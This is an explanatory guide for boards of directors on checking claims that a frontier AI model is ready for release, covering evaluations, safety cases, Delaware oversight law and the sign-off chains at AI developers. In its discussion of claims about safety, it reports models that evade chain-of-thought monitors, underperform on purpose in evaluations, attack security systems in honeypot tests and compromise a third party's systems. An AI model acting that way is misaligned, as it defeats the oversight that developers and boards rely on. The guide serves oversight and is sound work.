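# How a board can test the claim that a frontier AI model is ready for release

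## What management claims when it says a model is ready

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, its executives may give the board of directors or a board committee a launch recommendation, which is a statement that the company should release the model, with supporting papers. Directors have to judge whether to believe the statement when the launch date is near, the covering paper is short, and the people who wrote it know far more about the model than anyone on the board. The practical way to judge it is to ask what evidence supports each part.

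Companies rarely publish board papers, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, gives a fair idea of what one might look like. Most of its seven numbered points report improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but one reports a setback, as Astra is better than Sol at hiding incriminating reasoning from OpenAI's monitors. Two days earlier, OpenAI had stated its conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026), writing that it believed "Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

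That sentence is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI made the judgement under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not cover bad medical advice to one user or political persuasion. OpenAI handles political persuasion through other policies, although its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. "Sufficiently" is also not defined by a number. A director could accept the sentence as true and still know little about most of the ways the model might hurt people.

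### How a model reaches the point of release

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, first using very large amounts of data and later by rewarding good answers and successful actions (reinforcement learning). Along the way, engineers save copies called checkpoints, which can differ a good deal from week to week in what they can do and what they refuse to do. The company picks one checkpoint, adds safeguards, and fixes settings such as which tools the model may use. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as refusal training, monitoring of use, and limits on who gets access. With its safeguards and settings in place, the exact version that the company proposes to release is called the release candidate. Staff often use a model before the public does, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment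 as separate stages with their own protections.

An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI puts every model that its framework covers through automated evaluations, and adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts, where it wants more evidence. For each automated evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score at which the model may have reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. The two thresholds are High, which requires adequate safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development too. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would reach Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

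Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task when given one plain instruction may succeed with better tools, more attempts or further training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists full elicitation among the intentions that developers share. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with people or programs trying to make the model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI separates it from expert probing, in which specialists explore what a "helpful-only" model (one without the usual refusals) can do. In a launch paper, "external expert testing" could mean either probing, which gives evidence about ability, or red-teaming, which gives evidence about protection.

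Management does all of this work or hires others to do it. It also proposes how much residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, the company should accept. The board asks for information, challenges the reasoning, and can overrule management, but it does not rerun the tests. At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee decides whether to launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and require reports, and the board may reverse it. Companies sometimes call off a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

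### The six claims inside "ready"

When management tells a board that a model is ready, it makes at least six claims: the company tested the right things, it resolved the serious findings, its safety argument is complete, it had enough time, the required people approved, and an accurate written record exists. Any of these can be false while the others are true. A claim can also be true as worded and still mislead the board, even if nobody intends that.

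To check the claim about testing, a board can ask for the test plan and the report of results, which OpenAI calls a Capabilities Report. A useful report records, for every test, the checkpoint, the tools available to the model and the safeguards that were active. Management may truthfully say "We completed our evaluations" even if those evaluations didn't cover important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access to a model trained for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. A subtler problem is that tests may use different configurations of the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the results on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) come from the model without its production safeguards, while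 the results for users under 18 come from a model with the protections for that age group in place. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who assumes every figure describes the same product will misread some of them.

When management says a finding is "resolved," the team may have removed its cause, blocked only the prompt that exposed it, lowered its severity rating, or decided to live with it. A board can tell which from a register that lists each finding, its fix, and a retest on the release candidate. OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. This showed that the old attacks no longer worked, but not how the model would handle new ones, so the company also began a new wave of automated red-teaming. That wave was still under way on September 1, when OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient. By September 3, it reported that new rounds were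 done. A director who had only the September 1 text would have needed to ask what the company would do if the remaining attacks succeeded.

A complete safety argument should be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's closest equivalent for a release is its Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work, the residual risk, and the limits of the information. For this report, "complete" may mean only that every section has been filled in. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the policy's sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

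OpenAI's 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High capability. For Critical capability, it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a partial pause in training and promised to revise the framework. Two weeks later it named the two dangers that safeguards for its Astra model had to cover, malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself, and judged the safeguards sufficient. That is a reasonable outline of a standard, but a director would still want the internal document that turned it into pass marks, dated before the judgement. OpenAI is fairly candid about how far the practice has to go. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published after Astra's release, calls safety cases an "aspirational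 north star".

To judge whether there was enough time for testing, a board needs a dated log showing when the company fixed the release candidate, when each group of testers received it, when their results came back, and what changed afterwards. Total testing time can be long even when testers had the final version only briefly. For example, in its account of GPT-4o on the page for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says red-teamers worked with "various snapshots" for several months before deployment. That period includes time spent on checkpoints, and OpenAI gives no figure for the version that the public received.

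Approval should produce a record that names each person or body that had to review or approve the release, along with the version they approved, their conditions and any dissent. Management's claim that "we followed our process" is weaker evidence than it appears, because its value depends on what the process permits. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without its participation. Management could therefore overrule the group, or decide before it had finished its review, and still have followed the process.

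References to outside review need similar care. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of a risk argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. If management told the board that "METR reviewed our assessment", the statement would be true, but a director might easily think METR had tested the models.

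The public part of the record is the model card, which reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards (OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs a system card). Before a launch, a board can ask for the draft card and the underlying results. Even a company that takes the card seriously can publish errors. On September 22, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because it had run the earlier tests with the wrong configuration. An accurate card can also mislead if its caveats are inadequate. On September 9, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caveat would change how a careful reader interprets the alignment results, even if the scores stayed the same.

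### Three different meanings of "safe"

Suppose management writes in a launch paper that there is little risk of a model breaking into a power company's network. This could be any of three claims, and the paper may well use the word "safe" for all of them. A claim about capability means that the model cannot break in. A claim about safeguards means that the model can, but refusals, monitoring and access limits keep users from getting it to do so. A claim about behaviour means that the model can, but does not tend to do such things of its own accord.

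OpenAI lists eight claims that could support a finding that safeguards are sufficient, and groups them by the source of danger. Three concern malicious users, and five concern a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Sorting the claims by what they assert is more helpful to a director.

| Claim in OpenAI's framework | What kind of claim it is | Evidence that OpenAI suggests |
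|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | Capability | Evaluations of whether the model can carry out long sequences of actions alone |
| Robustness to misuse | Safeguard | Red-teaming that records success for a given effort; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring | Safeguard | Red-teaming of detection systems; response times; time taken to patch a known jailbreak |
| Trust-based access | Safeguard | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |
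| System oversight | Safeguard | Detection rates against an agent that testers have trained to misbehave |
| System architecture | Safeguard | Attacks on the model's isolation and permissions |
| Value alignment | Behaviour | Attempts to provoke harmful acts; reports and monitoring from earlier deployments |
| Instruction alignment | Behaviour | Large-scale use or testing in realistic settings |

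One success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability. It also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and it no longer reruns capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, a practice it calls "flawed". A low score from a model that refuses could mean either that it lacks the ability or that it declined the task, and the two call for different precautions. Even a sound overall conclusion can rest on a doubtful capability claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

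Safeguards should be judged by how much effort an attacker needs to get past them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would get through at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers that OpenAI runs around the model make success harder, so this calculation does not estimate actual risk. But because repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success, a director should ask for results by number of attempts, which OpenAI gives in the system card for one set of jailbreak tests. Some safeguard claims need evidence from outside the model. Trust-based access, for example, relies on checking customers' identities, and no test of the model can show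 that those checks work.

Claims about a model's behaviour need many observations in realistic conditions. After agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised a third party's systems, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a task and place security systems within reach that it might attack instead. With production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated that evaluation, and Astra never did. The Astra result is hard to interpret because the post doesn't give the number of tests. By a standard rule of thumb, if a model never fails in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after a hundred tests and 0.1% after three thousand. For an agent that performs a million comparable tasks a day, a 0.1% rate would mean a thousand failures daily. The rule also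 assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. This is partly why OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use.

Launch arguments usually combine the three kinds of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in one numbered sequence that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it occurred. Combining claims gives some protection if one fails, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. OpenAI could not argue that Astra lacked dangerous cybersecurity capabilities, because it had found that the model had them, so its argument rested on safeguards and behaviour. One safeguard checks the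 model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, for signs of misconduct. But OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. The company pointed out that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions overall. This reply is also a claim about behaviour, so a director who accepts it is relying on Astra's good conduct to make up for a weaker monitor.

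## What directors may demand, and when they may rely on management

A director has a legal right to see most of the evidence behind a launch recommendation, and some legal protection for relying on management's account of it. For most frontier AI companies, both the right and the protection come from Delaware corporate law. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is a Texas one. Companies sometimes reincorporate in another state, so a director should check the current charter before assuming that Delaware law applies.

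### The right to see the records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a director inspect corporate records for any purpose reasonably related to serving on the board. Deciding whether to release a model is clearly such a purpose. In *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*, Manwaring (2016) describes the director's access as "virtually unfettered". Each director holds this right individually, so a sceptical director doesn't need other directors' votes. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

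The right covers only existing records. A director could use it to get the test results, the register of red-team findings, or the log showing when testers received the release candidate, but not to order a missing test. That requires the board to act. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the company's business under the board's direction, so a majority can order a retest, hire an outside expert or postpone the vote. Boards can also delegate such powers to a committee, as OpenAI has done with its Safety and Security Committee. In practice, directors get nearly everything by asking, since a lawsuit against their own company is unlikely to finish before the launch date.

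Stockholders have a narrower right than directors. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) summarise amendments to section 220 that specify the core documents a company must produce. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these include board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions. If a release goes badly, the plaintiffs' lawyers may well read the launch paper. Manwaring wrote nine years before these amendments, so a director who expects a fight over raw test logs should have a lawyer check the current wording.

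### When reliance protects a director

Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A board therefore doesn't have to repeat an evaluation to rely on the result.

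In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about severance pay at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed six ways a plaintiff can defeat a board's defense that it relied on an expert. The plaintiff can show that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, relied in bad faith, had no reasonable basis for thinking the subject was within the expert's competence, or chose the expert carelessly. The plaintiff can also show that the issue was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said, or that the decision was so bad that it amounted to waste or fraud.

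Suppose the covering paper for a launch meeting describes red-teaming as complete, but the head of red-teaming told a director two days earlier that one round was still running. That director can't rely on the paper in good faith without asking about the discrepancy. The adviser's competence matters too, because a cybersecurity firm's clean report is no reason to believe that a model won't help someone make a pathogen.

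Directors may be unable to rely on a briefing that tells them too little. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a twenty-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, without seeing any documents that supported the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the presentation was not a report on which they could rely. Directors who made the same mistake today would be unlikely to pay damages, because company charters now routinely remove damages for breaches of the duty of care. Even without such a clause, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on those facts, according to H2O's *The Duty of Care*, part of an open online casebook. Atkins (2014), however, argued in *Reliance by Directors* that section 141(e), as courts then applied it, gave conscientious directors too little protection.

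### The duty of oversight

Beyond the rules on what a director may inspect and rely on, a separate line of cases, starting with *Caremark* (1996), covers what a board must do. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid out about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients. In approving a settlement of the stockholders' suit, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that a system exists to bring them the information they need. As *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recalls, he also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

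The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known they were not doing their job. The bank's directors won because the bank had a reasonable system, even though it had not worked. But the court also classed oversight failures as breaches of the duty of loyalty. This increased the risk to directors, because a charter can excuse carelessness but, as Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* explains, it cannot excuse bad faith.

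For thirteen years after *Stone*, most oversight claims failed early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Listeria in its plants had led to three deaths and a recall of every product. The lower court had dismissed the claim on the grounds that the complaint was about how well the reporting system worked, not whether one existed. The Supreme Court disagreed because the system existed only below the board. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular process for hearing about it from management, and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes showed no sign that they had told the directors.

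Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food-safety regulations, but the court held that this didn't show that the board was monitoring anything. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's key sentence, which concerns a board that "has undertaken no efforts to make sure it is informed" about a compliance issue central to the business. A company whose main product is a frontier model would find it hard to argue that the model's safety is a side issue.

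### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing stockholders obtained board records under section 220 and sued the directors. When Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn decided in September 2021 whether the case could go ahead, she had to take the complaint's well-supported allegations as true.

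No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and management had no standing obligation to report on it. Directors got occasional reports, but managers chose the contents, which were mostly favourable or strategic. Managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board.

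After the first crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg assured Boeing's directors that the aircraft was safe. Their first call about the crash was more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. According to the complaint, they treated the crash largely as a public-relations and legal problem, did not look into whether the aircraft should keep flying, and decided in February 2019 to delay an internal investigation. Even without engineering expertise, they could have asked what the flight-control system MCAS did, why it depended on one sensor, and what Boeing's own engineers thought of the risk.

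Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed because the board had no system of its own for monitoring safety before the first crash and ignored an obvious red flag afterwards. Bad faith also requires knowledge, and Zurn found grounds to infer it, partly from public statements about the board's safety work that the board's records did not support. As in *Marchand*, the company's dealings with its regulator could not replace the board's oversight.

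The ruling established only that the claim was strong enough to continue, and the parties settled before trial. Zurn recounts in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that the settlement called for a payment of $237.5 million to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, require regular safety reports to the board, and separate the roles of chief executive and chair. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, took the case as a reminder to document safety oversight in a form that the company can produce to stockholders. That's sound advice, though good minutes can't protect a board that did not oversee safety.

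### How far liability reaches

The reforms did not prevent another accident. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never replaced them. Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. This time safety had come up at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The plaintiffs listed, over 95 pages, reports that they considered red flags. Zurn objected that treating these reports as red flags would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it implies conscious disregard. It must also resemble what later went wrong.

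A 2023 compliance report warned the audit committee that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn treated this as a known problem that management was working on. Other reports mentioned letters of investigation from the aviation regulator, but Zurn didn't count these as red flags about missing removal records, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the directors knew exactly what the letters were about. That standard may be a fair test of disloyalty, but it is a poor guide to a launch decision. A director who learns that red-teamers have raised objections should ask what they are, even if not knowing would be easier to defend in court.

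Zurn also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but courts usually defer to them on commercial judgements such as production targets. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI, because releasing a model can cause serious harm without breaking any statute, and a company's own safety policy isn't legislation. A court might therefore treat a decision to accept some residual risk as ordinary business judgement. Plaintiffs may have a stronger case if the company breached a statutory duty to publish safety information.

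*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, suggests that the ruling may have narrowed directors' and officers' liability for oversight failures. Wachtell Lipton (2026) saw it as reaffirming that the law expects a good-faith effort from directors, not omniscience. On either reading, the ruling mainly helps boards that have a working reporting system, and a board without one would still be exposed to liability under *Marchand*.

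A board that asked for the test results and received false ones is in a stronger position than a board that never asked and so has no answer to rely on. It can cite its question, the answer and section 141(e), unless it had reason to doubt the answer. The officer who lied would be in a much worse position than the board, since Delaware officers owe fiduciary duties of their own. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain a route for escalating them, and keep a record made at the time. For a launch, that record should include the directors' questions and the answers they got, as well as the vote.

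### Public benefit corporations and AI cases

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore treat harm to outsiders as a reason in itself to delay a profitable launch, while a director of an ordinary corporation has to justify the delay as good for the company and its stockholders, at least in the long run.

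This gives directors more freedom to refuse a launch, but it gives the public little power to force them to refuse. Only stockholders, not the people affected, can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The directors' decision will stand if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its 2025 restructuring, when it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues.

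How a court would apply any of this to the release of a model is uncertain. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at Akerman found no final Delaware decision that applies *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. Alphabet stockholders have sued in California federal court over what they call ignored red flags, but Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes claims about copyright and biometric data, not whether a model was safe to release.

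### Asking for evidence without redoing the work

There is a serious argument that boards should leave these judgements to engineers. Directors work part-time, and few could tell a good evaluation from a bad one. If they overrule specialists on technical points, they may replace an informed judgement with an uninformed one and make it unclear who is responsible. Engineers might also start writing papers for the board that are easy to defend but less candid about doubt. Section 141(e) exists partly because, as H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* puts it, directors "can't be expected to verify every detail presented to them".

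Directors can't be expected to redo the technical work, but most of the questions they need to ask are simpler. They can check whether the model in the results table is the one management wants to release by comparing two version numbers. They can check whether the team fixed a serious finding before or after the last test by comparing two dates. Blue Bell's directors needed only to see the results from the people who swabbed the factory floor. A director can also ask who disagreed with the recommendation, and why, without taking a side on the technical point.

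Some questions do need expertise, such as whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. A director who can't judge the answer can ask the board to hire someone who can, preferably from outside the reporting line of the executives proposing the launch. If the company chooses that person with care, section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance on their advice too. Finding an expert takes time, so a board that starts looking in the week of the launch may have to delay the release or vote without one.

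## Who signs off and who can stop a launch

Delaying a release takes authority as well as expertise, and directors may have no fixed place in the company's sign-off chain, the sequence of people and bodies that must review or approve a release. OpenAI's published policy leaves the launch decision to the chief executive, while at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one other officer. Neither company's policy requires a board vote before an ordinary launch, so the release goes ahead unless the directors step in.

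### OpenAI's chain

OpenAI first decides whether its Preparedness Framework applies to a release. The framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides doubtful cases. If management tells the board that an update fell outside the framework, a director can ask who decided that and when.

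For a model covered by the framework, staff run the automated evaluations and compile a Capabilities Report, which goes to the advisory group. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. It considers both the scores and how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not settle the question. If it finds that the model has not crossed a threshold, it can recommend taking no further action.

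If the model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing risk. The request is reasonable, but it means the group has been told to consider delay before the board hears from it. A director who wants to know what the group would have asked for with another month should ask its members.

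The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. That person also appoints the advisory group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can bypass the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". This arrangement has the advantage of making one identifiable person responsible for the outcome, and it prevents a divided committee from holding up an urgent fix. But under these rules, a recommendation to launch could reflect only the view of a chair whom the chief executive chose, so the board should ask what each member thought.

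The board comes last in OpenAI's framework, which lets the Safety and Security Committee review the decision and the full board reverse it. The company's earlier *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) went somewhat further. It promised that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", would have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. By the time of the update, the committee had reviewed the test results for o1, an early reasoning model, and the criteria OpenAI used to judge it fit for launch.

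When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's statement of no objection gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee power to require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee can therefore object to a danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the operating company's board meetings as an observer, not a director.

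The committee can halt a launch, but none of these published terms requires it to vote before one, so it can use that power only if it gets the papers in time. A committee member should ask for a fixed minimum period between receiving the advisory group's recommendation and the release.

A director also needs to know which rules are in force. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025, six months before the agreement with the attorneys general, so anyone who reads it alone will underestimate the committee's authority. OpenAI (2026) wrote on May 28 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It was still using the framework on August 7, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. OpenAI then promised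 a revision, so management should state in the launch paper which version it applied and whether the rules changed between the tests and the vote.

OpenAI's releases in the European Union involve a second board. The Frontier Governance Framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's most capable models there, and the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. But the document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

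Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, six days after Astra's release. He is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI early in his career and later led AI safety work at a US government institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. Management therefore can't cite his presence as evidence that a model is safe. He does add alignment expertise to a committee whose chair, Kolter, already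 brought expertise in machine learning.

### Anthropic's chain

Anthropic organises its sign-off chain around Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks of all its covered models together. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and is the latest version on the list that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2.

Staff experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal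 feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect directors.

The directors therefore normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They may not see a new Risk Report for that launch, because Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each model. The August 2026 report, for example, came out about three months before Claude Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant deployment decisions. A director who asks for the approval of a particular launch should expect to receive that officer's decision and the analysis behind it, and should check that the analysis covers the release candidate.

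Two executives approve a Risk Report, but the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve it when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that a company's models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether that argument played a major role, and the two executives can avoid a board vote by concluding that it did not. A director can ask whether management would still release the model if no competitor had anything similar. If the answer is no, the board should vote on the report.

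OpenAI handles the same argument differently. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It does not need a board vote, so the same reasoning in a launch paper could require the directors' consent at one company and only a public statement at the other.

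Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The board and the Trust can each declare that a report meets the second condition. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review whenever it wants one, and has had to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the executives have already approved it by then, which makes the review less helpful. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board's.

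In November 2026 it became harder to tell whether a model counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model. The difference may determine whether outside review is compulsory, so directors would benefit from having management's interpretation in writing.

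### Who can say no, and what silence means

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, leaves the decision to internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds can become generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds its safety case adequate. The bodies it names for reviewing the company's response to a threshold include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A September 2025 revision extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments. The process has no separate step for the directors of Alphabet, the parent company, so a director would need to ask which council approved a release and who sat on it.

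The three chains differ most in what happens when a reviewer says nothing.

| Body | Its part in an ordinary launch | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive can decide anyway |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can review, require safeguards or halt the release | The launch goes ahead |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve | The release lacks approval |
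| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive Risk Reports after approval | The launch goes ahead, unless marginal risk played a major role |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Judge the safety case of a model that has reached a threshold | The release should wait |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a launch usually goes ahead unless directors object. This is only the default, since a board that directs a Delaware company's business can overrule management whatever the safety policy says. But directors often have only days to organise an objection and may have no meeting scheduled, so objecting takes much more effort than letting a launch happen.

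In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest a fairly easy remedy, requiring board sign-off before Anthropic deploys any model above a set level of capability. Neither version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which they analysed, nor version 3.4 has such a rule. Requiring a vote on every release would be a mistake, because companies update models so often that directors would soon approve them by habit. Management could then cite the board's approval as if directors had examined the release carefully. A threshold would keep the votes few enough for directors to prepare for them.

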